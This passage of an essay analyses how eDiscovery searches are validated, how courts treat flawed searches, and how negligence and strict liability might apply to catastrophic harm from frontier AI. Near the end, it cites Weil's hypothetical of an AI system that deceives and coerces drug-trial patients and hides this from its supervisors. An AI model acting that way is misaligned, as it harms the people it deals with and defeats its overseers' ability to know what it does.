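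Reading them matters because some responsive documents are more valuable than others. Grossman and Cormack suggest that in a typical search, 70 per cent or more of the responsive documents will resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a minority look different and matter a great deal. A search of a poultry company's files could reach 80 per cent recall by finding only routine price reports, and miss the three emails in which a manager discussed prices with a competitor.

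The protocol has one large gap. It measures recall only among the documents left after any keyword search and treats that collection as complete, so the figure leaves out relevant documents the keywords removed. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter closes the gap by also sampling 1,600 of the documents the keywords excluded.

### Checking until the search passes

A validation check can also go wrong if it is repeated. Typically a team searches until it seems to be finding little new, samples the discarded documents, and stops if the result is good enough. Otherwise it adds the sample to the software's training data, searches some more and draws another sample. Lewis and colleagues show that this biases the final estimate, because the process is most likely to stop on a sample that, by chance, makes the search look better than it is.

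Suppose an inadequate search has a one-in-five chance of passing any single check by luck. If the team checks it five times without improving it, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Real searches usually improve between checks, so the problem will often be smaller. This can happen to an honest team, though a party that wanted to manipulate the number could exploit it.

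Lewis and colleagues prove the point with a simple case in which every document in a collection is relevant and the team wants to find half of them. Before starting, the team picks ten documents at random as markers, and it stops when it has found five, which suggests 50 per cent recall. But ten random markers divide a collection into eleven gaps of equal average size, so the fifth marker is on average only 5/11 of the way through, and true recall at that point averages about 45 per cent.

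A team can avoid this problem by fixing a stricter stopping point in advance. To be 95 per cent confident of reaching 80 per cent recall, a team with 50 randomly chosen responsive documents as markers must keep searching until it has found 45 of them, or 90 per cent. With only 14 markers it must find all 14, while with 457 it can stop at 380, or 83 per cent. Collecting markers takes a lot of reading. At 2 per cent prevalence, a team would have to read about 2,500 random documents to collect 50. But Lewis and colleagues found that collecting more markers usually reduced the total amount of review, because a team with few markers often searches far longer than it needs to. In one of their simulations with 14 markers, the longest run did not stop until the 759th of 805 batches.

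A team can avoid the bias more simply by drawing one fresh sample after the search is finished and using that sample only to report the result. This doesn't help if the result is bad and the search has to resume. The Broiler Chicken order requires the parties to repeat validation "as warranted", so the same bias is possible in principle. Its effect is probably limited, because no particular number ends the search and someone has to look at the missed documents each time.

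### Whose idea of "responsive"?

Whether a document is responsive is a judgment on which competent people disagree, but all of these calculations treat it as a fact. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally good teams review the same documents, each will accept as responsive no more than about 70 per cent of those the other accepted.

This means that when an independent expert checks the work of one careful human reviewer, the best recall anyone should expect is about 70 per cent. Grossman and Cormack think lawyers misread this finding and turned it into a pass mark, so that 70 or 75 per cent recall became "adequate" however anyone measured it. A team that grades its search against its own earlier decisions can report 70 per cent recall when an independent expert would have given it at most 49 per cent (70% × 70%).

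*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares reviewers who know how the software labelled a document to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. It also objects to reporting the result of one stage of a search as the result of the whole search. If keywords keep 70 per cent of the responsive documents, the software keeps 80 per cent of those and human reviewers accept 75 per cent of what remains, overall recall is 70% × 80% × 75%, or 42 per cent, though a party could truthfully say that its software achieved 80 per cent.

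In their 2020 chapter, they suggested a fairer comparison, which they said nobody had yet used. Two equally qualified teams would independently review the same validation sample. One team's decisions would serve as the answer key, and the other team would be a control. If the search scored as well as the control team, it would be about as good as having people read everything. The pass mark would then be based on how well human reviewers can do on those documents instead of on a round number.

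### Generative AI against the older methods

A recent dispute about Relativity's aiR, the tool LinkedIn used, shows how much these choices can change a result. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR achieved 88 per cent recall in a test, against 64 per cent for Relativity's older machine-learning tool. aiR's precision was lower, at 29 per cent against 39. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 responsive, so every recall figure depends on those 73 documents. The 95 per cent intervals for recall were 78 to 94 per cent for aiR and 52 to 75 per cent for the older tool.

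Those intervals do not overlap, which would normally suggest a real difference. But Cormack and Grossman later reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the two tools had been given different tasks. Contract lawyers read the older tool's selections and could reject them, while aiR's selections counted without any human check. The contract lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so any tool whose selections they reviewed would lose about a third of its recall. When Cormack and Grossman gave both tools the same task, the older one did better each time.

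| Recall, by who makes the final decision | Contract lawyers | The tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity's aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| Relativity's older tool | 64% | 97.2% |

They conclude that aiR is comparable to the older tool and to manual review. They don't claim that the older tool is better, because the differences are within the sampling error and using the older tool without a human check would probably cost too much, since people have to label so many documents along the way. They also tested S-CAL, a machine-learning method about ten years old, which roughly matched aiR after training on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions.

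The expert and the contract lawyers often disagreed. Of all the documents that either marked responsive, both marked only 32 per cent, which is within the range of 16 to 35 per cent that earlier studies found for professional reviewers. An archivist who judged the same documents twice had an overlap of only 60 to 81 per cent between the two rounds. Part of aiR's 88 per cent may therefore reflect how closely the person who wrote its prompts agreed with the expert about what "responsive" meant.

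Both sides have a stake in the result. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, cite a company study that reported 96 per cent recall for generative AI and about 55 per cent for human reviewers. Cormack and Grossman hold the patent on S-CAL. However, they worked from data that Redgrave shared, and they acknowledge the limits of the test. It covers only one case, the subject was so widely publicised that a language model may have an unusual advantage, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

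### Testing the method before the search

A court that finds a single search too hard to measure could ask whether the party used a good method, but it would need more than the method's name. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* notes that vendors put the label "TAR" on many products that nobody has tested, and that a party can use a tested tool in an untested way. Even naming a specific technique does not show that the party followed it properly. Grossman and Cormack also dismiss a party's bare claim of "75% recall", because the figure does not show that anyone calculated it by a valid method, or that the search or the production was reasonable.

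They argue that recall is most useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, as medical researchers compare treatments. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures most patients. A doctor treating one patient can check whether the fever has fallen, but a lower temperature does not prove that the infection has gone, and stopping the drug at that point would be a mistake. Similarly, a high recall estimate for one search is encouraging but does not prove that the search succeeded.

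Grossman and Cormack therefore call for both kinds of evidence in their 2020 chapter. Researchers should establish in advance that a tool and the procedure for using it work on many different searches, and the party should then check its own result. Neither, they say, is a substitute for the other. Much more effort can go into advance testing, because the results apply to many cases. For a NIST trial in 2016, six professional reviewers spent six weeks labelling documents for 34 simulated searches of emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Hardly any litigant could pay for that. Very few commercial tools had gone through such a test when the chapter appeared.

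The 2021 article suggests that courts judge whether a method is reasonable by asking the questions they already ask about expert evidence, such as whether anyone has tested the technique and what its error rate is. One obstacle is the court time this can take. In Kleen Products, a 2012 case about search methods, the judge held two full days of evidence hearings and 11 conferences with the parties, then essentially told them to work it out themselves. A recognised body could instead test each tool once and certify it for use in every case. As of January 2021, Grossman and Cormack knew of no organisation that did this, and the international standard for electronic discovery did not cover how to measure a tool's effectiveness.

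## What do courts do when a reasonable search proves flawed?

Even a careful search misses documents, and some of them turn up later. Judges then excuse the flaw, order more checking, repair the damage without blaming anyone, or penalise the party that searched. A party that followed a reasonable process usually avoids a penalty but may still have to help repair the damage.

### Excusing a few mistakes

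Three Black New Yorkers sued the city over its affordable-housing lotteries, some of which reserve half the flats for people who already live in the area. They claimed that this kept the city segregated. The city's reviewers first read documents one by one, but this was slow, so the judge told the city to use TAR. The software learned partly from the reviewers' earlier decisions.

A production error then let the plaintiffs read five documents that the city had marked non-responsive and replaced with placeholder pages. The city admitted that two of the five were "arguably responsive". The plaintiffs argued that mistakes like these had mistrained the software, the same worry that later arose in FTC v. Uber.

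In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), Magistrate Judge Katharine Parker upheld the city's document review process. The city had told her privately how it trained its reviewers and its software, which learned from more than 7,000 documents and was then validated. She considered 20 doubtful decisions. Five involved the documents the plaintiffs had found, and the other 15 involved documents the city had withheld as privileged before dropping that claim and relabelling them non-responsive. Parker did not think that 20 mistakes among 100,000 reviewed documents cast doubt on the software.

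Her comparison with 100,000 is weak because nobody had checked all the other documents for mistakes. The plaintiffs saw the five only by accident, and the 15 came from a sample of 80. The city's validation was probably better evidence, but the plaintiffs couldn't see it.

Parker's order was more cautious than her calculations suggested it needed to be. The city had to hand over the 20 documents, along with random samples of 300 and 100 documents it had marked non-responsive. It also had to search six officials' files again with the plaintiffs' 665 extra search terms, as it had offered to do. She refused to make the city reveal the score below which its software rejected a document. If the samples suggested gaps, the sides were to discuss retraining the software.

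She said that courts should not supervise a party's search without good cause, such as gross negligence or the absence of specific documents that probably exist. She found no gross negligence, but she held that a few visible mistakes and a low rate of responsive documents justified a sample.

### How much do missed documents matter?

Excusing missed documents makes sense if they contained nothing new to the other side. In *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, Roitblat (2022) argues that missed documents seldom contain new information. Lawyers need facts, and many documents may repeat the same fact, so a search can miss half the documents and still find every topic. He compares this to collecting trading cards from packets of gum, where someone who already has many cards mostly gets duplicates.

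Suppose a search finds 50,000 relevant documents and misses another 50,000, so recall is 50 per cent. None of the documents it found mentions a certain topic. The topic is probably rare, because if 0.006 per cent of relevant documents mentioned it, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of the 50,000 found documents did. At that rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the missed documents mentions it. Roitblat multiplies the two figures to get a 4.75 per cent chance that the search missed the topic and more searching could find it. At 80 per cent recall, he gets 2.6 per cent.

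He also tested the idea on about 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through before every topic had appeared. In 95 per cent of the shuffles he needed no more than 2.2 million pages, or 18 per cent of the collection. In a smaller test on several thousand messages, two machine-learning methods each found about 80 per cent of the relevant messages, which covered all 100 topics.

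Roitblat acknowledges that his model does not account for how important each fact is, or for documents that lawyers read but fail to understand, as when "chocolates" turned out to be a code word for a bribe.

The 4.75 per cent figure applies only to one topic of one particular rarity. If a fact appears in a single relevant document, and the search is equally likely to find any relevant document, a search with 50 per cent recall has a 50 per cent chance of missing that fact. At 80 per cent recall the chance is 20 per cent, so the search would miss two of ten such facts on average. If three documents mention the fact, the chance of missing all three at 80 per cent recall is under 1 per cent. Roitblat's argument works for facts that several documents repeat, but not for a single incriminating email. His web data could not test the single-document case, since even the rarest topic appeared on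 about 17 pages.

The documents a search misses may also be concentrated in one topic. Guha and colleagues describe a problem called hidden stratification, which can arise when a party uses one model to answer requests about two topics. If most of the responsive documents concern the first topic, the model may learn to recognise those and miss documents on the second. Overall recall could then be high even though the search missed almost everything on the second topic.

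Roitblat also suggests that low recall may be enough in practice, because the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were satisfied with their searches. But they were satisfied because they greatly overestimated how much they had found.

### Ordering more checking

A judge can order a check before anyone has found a flaw. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc*, a 2018 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the plaintiffs accused the drug company Mallinckrodt of illegally inflating the price of Acthar, a treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants. Both sides agreed to search for documents by keyword but disagreed about what should follow. Mallinckrodt offered to discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing. The plaintiffs wanted it to read a random sample of the documents that no keyword had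 matched, large enough to give 95 per cent confidence with a 2-point margin of error.

Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample. He reasoned that any keyword search misses some relevant documents and sampling would show how many. Mallinckrodt complained about the cost but gave no evidence of it. The company also held most of the information, and the case involved very large sums. Johnston did not set a pass mark. Mallinckrodt had to hand over any responsive documents in the sample, and any further searching would have to be proportionate. He also said he might consider making the plaintiffs pay some of the cost.

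Johnston's approach avoids the main problem with Schulte v. LinkedIn, because the plaintiffs did not have to identify a deficiency first. But he, like Judge Bates in the kickbacks case, was setting rules for a future search.

In 2023 Philip Favro, a special master in the same federal district, had to decide what to do after a sample of discarded documents turned up very few relevant ones. In a patent dispute with O2COOL, Deal Genius had already had to redo part of its email search, and the new search produced 54 documents. Deal Genius then read a random 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 per cent.

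O2COOL asked Deal Genius to run one more search, for emails that mentioned neck fans and either of two named people. The search found 28 documents, all of them relevant. O2COOL then asked for a broader version without the word "neck", which matched 18 more documents, or 50 with their attachments and related emails. Deal Genius refused to review them, saying that O2COOL had missed a deadline and should have asked earlier. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro ordered Deal Genius to review all 50 and produce any that were relevant, because reviewing so few would be little burden.

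He also questioned the reliability of the elusion test because the sample had contained none of the 28 documents. Ahmadia and colleagues cite the case as an example of that doubt. But a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89 per cent of the time, so their absence is almost no evidence that the test was unreliable. The sample did contain two relevant documents, which implied about 490 among the discards, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 1,800. The test had already suggested that Deal Genius had missed more documents than the 54 it had just produced.

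The elusion rate looked low partly because Deal Genius had collected the entire mailboxes of two people, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. The extra mail made the discard set larger, which lowered the rate. Favro noticed this problem too, and added that reading more than 660,000 documents to find a few hundred would be disproportionate. O2COOL knew which names to look for, so its search terms could find some of those documents with much less work.

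### Repairing the damage without blame

In Brown v. Barnes & Noble, café managers sued for unpaid overtime and in 2017 requested documents about how the company had classified their jobs. Barnes & Noble produced some, but it waited to search the emails of its human resources chief and its top lawyer until the two sides had agreed on a method. They took six months to agree, and the review took another six. Days before discovery closed in September 2019, the company said it had found relevant emails in those accounts and was withholding them as privileged. The managers argued that the company should lose its privilege because of the delay, since it could have found the emails earlier by asking the two executives to look through their inboxes.

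Parker (2019), in *Brown v. Barnes and Noble, Inc*, held that the search was reasonable. An informal search could have altered the data attached to the emails, and the company would have had to pay for a second search later. The managers had also known about the delay and not protested. Parker criticised the company for leaving its list of withheld documents until the end, but she said the proper remedy was more time for discovery, if the managers needed it.

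The company still lost its privilege over communications about the café managers' jobs, but for an unrelated reason. It had argued that it classified the managers in good faith, so the managers were entitled to see whether it had ignored legal advice.

The problem in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, was that United Airlines produced too many documents. Passengers had accused the largest American airlines of conspiring to restrain trade. United used technology-assisted review (TAR) and agreed to reach an estimated recall of at least 75 per cent, and to aim higher if it could do so with reasonable precision. It also agreed to have people check a random validation sample and to report the raw counts so that the passengers could calculate recall and precision themselves.

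United sent its figures on 27 April 2018, one business day before its deadline. It reported 85 per cent recall and 58 per cent precision on its control set, a batch of hand-labelled documents that a team uses to test the software during training. But the passengers calculated 97.4 per cent recall and 16.7 per cent precision from the validation sample. The two sides exchanged emails about the discrepancy until late July, when United said it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones agreed with the sample.

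By then United had handed over more than 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive. If the figures it first reported had been right, the passengers would have received about 900,000 documents. Even with 70 lawyers reading, they couldn't finish in time, so they asked for another six months.

United replied that its precision was reasonable and that the passengers "got what they bargained for", because they had pushed for high recall. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly pointed out that the agreement mentioned precision too. She also held that the reasonableness of United's production was "irrelevant to the issue at hand", which was whether the passengers had been diligent and whether something unforeseen had delayed them. She granted the extension and said she would consider no further extensions. She called the problem a "glitch" and did not decide whether United had deliberately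 dumped documents on the passengers.

United's search was excellent if judged only by recall. The ruling gave the passengers' lawyers more time but no money, so they still had to sort through about 2.9 million useless documents.

### Where reasonableness fails as a defence

A party that relies on a reasonable process may have to prove that it used one. Creative Pipe gave its opponent, Victor Stanley, 165 documents and later said that they were privileged. It had run a keyword search to catch privileged documents before handing over the rest. Grimm (2008), in *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc*, weighed five factors:

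- the precautions the party took
- the number of documents it disclosed
- how much they revealed
- any delay in correcting the mistake
- the interests of justice

Creative Pipe had the burden of proof. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company did not tell the court which keywords it had used, how it had chosen them or whether it had tested them on a sample. Victor Stanley found the privileged documents before Creative Pipe noticed the mistake. Creative Pipe had also given up the chance of a court-approved agreement that would have protected its privilege if it disclosed documents by accident. Grimm ruled that the company had lost any privilege it had in the 165 documents.

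A few months later, Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence became law, as Seyfarth Shaw's *eDIGital Newsletter* (2010) notes. Under Rule 502(b), a party that accidentally discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. A party that searched carefully can still lose the privilege if it ignores the mistake afterwards. Creative Pipe would probably have lost under this rule too, because it could not show that its precautions were reasonable.

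Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is necessary to cure the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

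Johnston, the judge in the Rockford case, applied this rule in DR Distributors v. 21 Century Smoking (2021), a trademark dispute between two e-cigarette sellers. The lawyers for 21 Century Smoking let its owner, Brent Duke, search for documents himself and did not check his work. According to Reed Smith's *Compounded E-Discovery Mistakes Result in Seven-Figure Sanctions*, the lawyers did not understand that web-based email would not be on the company's hard drive. The defendants lost thousands of emails and chat messages.

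Sidley's *DR Distributors, LLC v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc* lists the three causes Johnston identified: incompetent lawyers, a client who was not honest with them, and a failure to document the process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois later counted more than 20 clear misrepresentations by Duke, several under oath.

Johnston did not find that the defendants intended to deprive DR Distributors of the data, so he could not use the harshest penalties in Rule 37(e). He relied on its milder measures and on other rules, including Rule 26(g), because the defendants had not made a reasonable investigation. eDiscovery Today's *Court Grants Several Significant Sanctions for Defendants' Discovery Failures, Part Two* (2021) reports that he gave them 30 days to carry out a reasonable search at their own expense. He also barred them from using some evidence and allowed the jury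 to hear about the lost messages. In October 2022 he awarded DR Distributors more than $2.5 million. Innovative Driven's *New ESI Sanctions Order Offers eDiscovery 101 Course for Lawyers* notes that he had made two of the defendants' former lawyers responsible for half of DR Distributors' legal fees.

A party can also run a search that is plainly too narrow. Sidley's *Gardner-Alfred v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* describes a 2023 case in which the bank asked the plaintiffs for documents about COVID-19. They produced only documents with a name for the virus within ten words of "natural", "CDC" or a word beginning with "immune". The judge made them pay much of the bank's discovery costs and allowed the jury to draw conclusions against them.

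### What separates excused flaws from penalised ones

The parties that escaped a penalty usually tested their searches, could explain them, told the truth about them and helped correct the mistakes, while the parties that judges penalised did little of this.

| Case | Testing | Records | Candour | Correction | Result for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield | Validated its software | Explained its process to the judge | Conceded two errors when challenged | Accepted the plaintiffs' search terms | Process upheld, samples ordered |
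| Brown | None described | Early search unclear | Kept the court informed | Found the emails through the agreed search | More time if needed |
| Domestic Airline | Checked a validation sample | Gave the raw counts | Admitted a wrong figure after three months | Could not fix it without starting again | Six more months |
| Victor Stanley | None shown | None shown | Did not reveal its keywords | Opponent found the mistake first | Privilege lost |
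| DR Distributors | Lawyers did not check the client's search | Process undocumented | Client made false statements | Almost none | New search, restrictions at trial, fees |

A party doesn't need a perfect record on all four. In Brown, Parker said it was unclear how the company had carried out its early search, but she had no reason to doubt its account. United reported a wrong figure, but it also supplied the counts that let the passengers notice the error. Correcting problems once they are found may matter most. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *Amateur Hour Is Over! DR Distributors LLC Offers Crash Course*, Johnston penalised the lawyers mainly because they took almost no reasonable steps after the problems came to light.

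Five cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, and the harm also differed between them. In Winfield, Brown and Domestic Airline, the documents still existed and the other side could get or use them. Victor Stanley had already seen Creative Pipe's privileged documents, and the messages in DR Distributors were gone. The courts' severity in those last two cases may partly reflect damage that nobody could undo. Under Rule 37(e), however, courts consider the party's conduct before the harm. If a party loses vital data despite taking reasonable steps, the rule provides no remedy, and its opponent has to go to trial without the evidence.

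## Does the courts' tolerance of error carry over to catastrophic harm?

The courts' tolerance of error carries over only in part. Courts forgive a careful party that misses some documents because a lawsuit limits the damage, and most of those limits are absent when a frontier model could kill thousands of people. But accident law still uses a standard of reasonableness as the stakes rise, and requires more care to meet it. For a few unusually dangerous activities, it makes the people responsible pay for the harm however careful they were.

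### Why courts can tolerate a missed document

Courts can sensibly forgive a missed document in discovery because the harm is bounded, the opposing party is watching, human reviewers also miss documents, and cost limits the search.

A party can usually lose no more than the lawsuit because of a missing document. A judge can order another search while the document still exists, but cannot undo a mass-casualty attack. A legal system can still function if bad searches spoil a few cases in every thousand. But if five developers each ran an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years would be about 10 per cent.

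The best reply is that most failures of frontier models are small, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it within hours, faster than most courts can order a new search. These are good reasons to tolerate bad code or an offensive answer. But nobody can recall the copies if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that theft or loss of control could happen during development, before there is any product to withdraw.

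**A watchful opponent.** The people an AI-assisted attack would kill have no lawyer asking for the developer's test results. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. A public model does face far more critics than any document production, because users, academics and rival companies all try to make it misbehave, and they often succeed. But they start only after the release, and they can't see which tests the developer ran or what it left out.

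A judge can accept software that misses a fifth of the responsive documents because people reading the same documents would probably miss as many. A regulator can judge some AI products in the same way, for example by comparing a self-driving car's crash rate with that of human drivers. For catastrophic risk from a frontier model, however, the obvious alternative is to delay the model, which creates far less of that risk. Developers can answer that delay deprives the public of the model's benefits and may let a less careful competitor release first. These are real reasons to accept a risk, but they don't show that the risk is low.

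No amount of testing can prove a model safe, so a certifier of frontier AI, like a judge, needs a limit on how much checking to require. Proportionality ties that limit to the amount at stake, so it would be much higher for frontier AI. The principle excuses a lawyer from spending $12 million to find the last few documents in a $1 million dispute. The same reasoning could require a developer to spend billions if the possible loss were $1 trillion.

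### The Hand formula

Negligence law, which requires people to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, has a formula for this comparison. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden (cost) of a precaution the defendant did not take, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens.

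Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, give an example in which the city of Duluth builds a drawbridge. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The expected damage equals the operator's cost when the yearly chance of a flood is 10 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected damage is $50,000, and the city can reasonably leave the bridge unattended. If it is 15 per cent, the expected damage is $150,000, and the city is negligent if it doesn't hire the operator.

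In principle, a reasonableness standard can be very demanding. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm (L), a figure from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024). A safeguard that lowered its yearly chance from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, so a developer that refused to spend $500 million a year on it would be negligent.

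The weak point is P. If one expert thinks the safeguard lowers the chance of harm by one in a thousand and another thinks one in a million, the reasonable budget is $1 billion by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. A court could call either figure reasonable. Duluth at least had 60 years of river levels to consult.

### Judging care after the harm

A jury is supposed to judge a precaution by what the defendant should have known before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski used the Duluth story to test whether people can do this. They played recordings of about 30 minutes, with slides, to 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group of 25 heard a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard a trial in which the city had not hired anyone, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. This group decided whether the city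 was liable.

Both groups heard largely the same evidence from six witnesses and had to apply the 10 per cent threshold. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8 per cent, but never as high as the new bridge.

| What participants heard | Precaution required | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Trial | 15 of 26 | 58% |
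| Trial, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 | 56% |

About three-quarters of the planning group thought the operator was unnecessary, but most people in the trial groups thought the city was negligent for reaching the same conclusion. In the version with a warning, the judge reminded participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but this made no significant difference.

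The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Nobody told the students that the plaintiff had the burden of proof, and a trial may encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. But a later experiment, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found hindsight bias among professional judges in a criminal case, so it is probably not limited to students.

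But a jury shouldn't completely ignore the outcome. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome reveals about the quality of a decision. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and that a careless developer has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a careful one. If all you know about a developer is that it had a serious accident, there is a 91 per cent chance that it was careless. Hindsight bias means giving the accident more weight than such a calculation supports.

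Hindsight can't bias a certifier who approves a model before release, but Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. If they are right, a certifier could honestly approve precautions that the same person would call reckless after a disaster.

### Industry custom and AI standards

A developer might defend its precautions by saying that its competitors take no more. Hand rejected that kind of defence in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Tugboats without working radio receivers had missed the weather reports warning of a storm, and cargo was lost. Some tugs carried radios, but carrying them was not the general custom. Hand still held the owners negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Kierans and colleagues explain the decision by the low price of a radio compared with the value of the cargo.

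The case matters for frontier AI because so few companies build the models. If all of them skipped a cheap and useful test, that would be the industry custom, but not necessarily reasonable.

Courts treat written standards similarly. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 cases that discussed industry standards and found that following a standard almost never settled a case for the defendant, and that breaking one was rarely enough by itself for the plaintiff to win. Courts mostly use standards as evidence. Legislatures can make compliance a complete defence but seldom do.

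Their evidence has limits. They found the cases by keyword search, and they used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the survey, which they then revised. At least one footnote appears to merge two unrelated cases. The main finding is still credible, because it agrees with The T.J. Hooper and with the legal treatises they cite.

Hurwitz and Lu argue that AI standards may deserve even less weight than older ones. An industry's custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience of accidents, and AI developers have had little time to gain that experience. Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework already carry legal force through negligence law. Both views can be right, because a court could treat ignoring a well-known framework as evidence of carelessness without accepting compliance as proof of reasonable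 care.

Many of these standards describe how a company should manage risk but set no safety level for the model. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect lawyers to argue about whether the developer had "a defensible safety process at all", which sounds much like a dispute over a document search. But they don't expect paperwork to be enough. In one of their examples, a company follows a risk-management framework for a chatbot companion aimed at young people, but the framework doesn't cover conversations about self-harm. A plaintiff could then argue that the process missed the most important risk.

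Pennsylvania goes further in lawsuits over defective designs. Its Supreme Court held in Sullivan v. Werner (2023) that a manufacturer can't use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that its product was not defective. The court reasoned that such evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead. Other states admit the evidence, so whether a developer can use its record of careful work in its defense could depend on the state.

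### Strict liability

Under strict liability, people are liable for harm from some activities even if they took perfect care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and flying rubble from someone's dynamite. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. The victim must prove that the activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Hurwitz and Lu note that the law once treated aviation this way.

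Strict liability is the closest accident law comes to an outcome standard, but it does not set a maximum level of risk. A company may continue a dangerous activity as long as it pays for the harm.

Strict liability makes the developer, rather than the people harmed, bear the risk that remains after reasonable care. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution with a model, expects $1 billion of profit from it, and still imposes $2 billion of expected harm on other people. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if the harm occurs, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect a net loss of $1 billion and would probably hold the model back, if it could be made to pay.

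Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they don't know what it is capable of. Weil adds two practical arguments. Courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Developers would also have a reason to invent new safety measures, whereas he thinks negligence only pushes them to adopt existing ones. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that negligence can require more than the usual practice, but the safeguard in that case, a radio, already existed. A court is unlikely to call a developer careless for failing to use a safeguard that nobody has invented.

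The first objection is that courts would have to extend the legal category considerably to cover software. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but using one is not, so it is unclear whether the activity would count as abnormal. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung say that strict liability may apply to AI developers in certain cases, but they worry that it could hinder innovation. A developer collects only part of the benefit of a useful model, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might abandon a model that would do more good than harm.

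Weil replies that governments should reward those wider benefits directly, through grants or prizes, rather than by letting developers impose risks for free. This is a good answer to the objection only if the grants or prizes exist and go to the right projects.

### The developer who cannot pay

A more serious problem for both kinds of liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion whose model has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will refuse to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would remove the entire risk. Weil observes that, in the worst case, there might not be a working legal system left to order the payment.

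Weil's solution makes developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that releasing such a system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

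The arithmetic works only if a near miss is certain to happen and lead to a lawsuit. If only one dangerous deployment in ten leads to such a lawsuit, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such cases are unlikely.

Present law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

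The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risk with less information, since the jury will have seen how the system failed. That is true, but Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that seeing the failure might also lead the jury to exaggerate how likely it had been.

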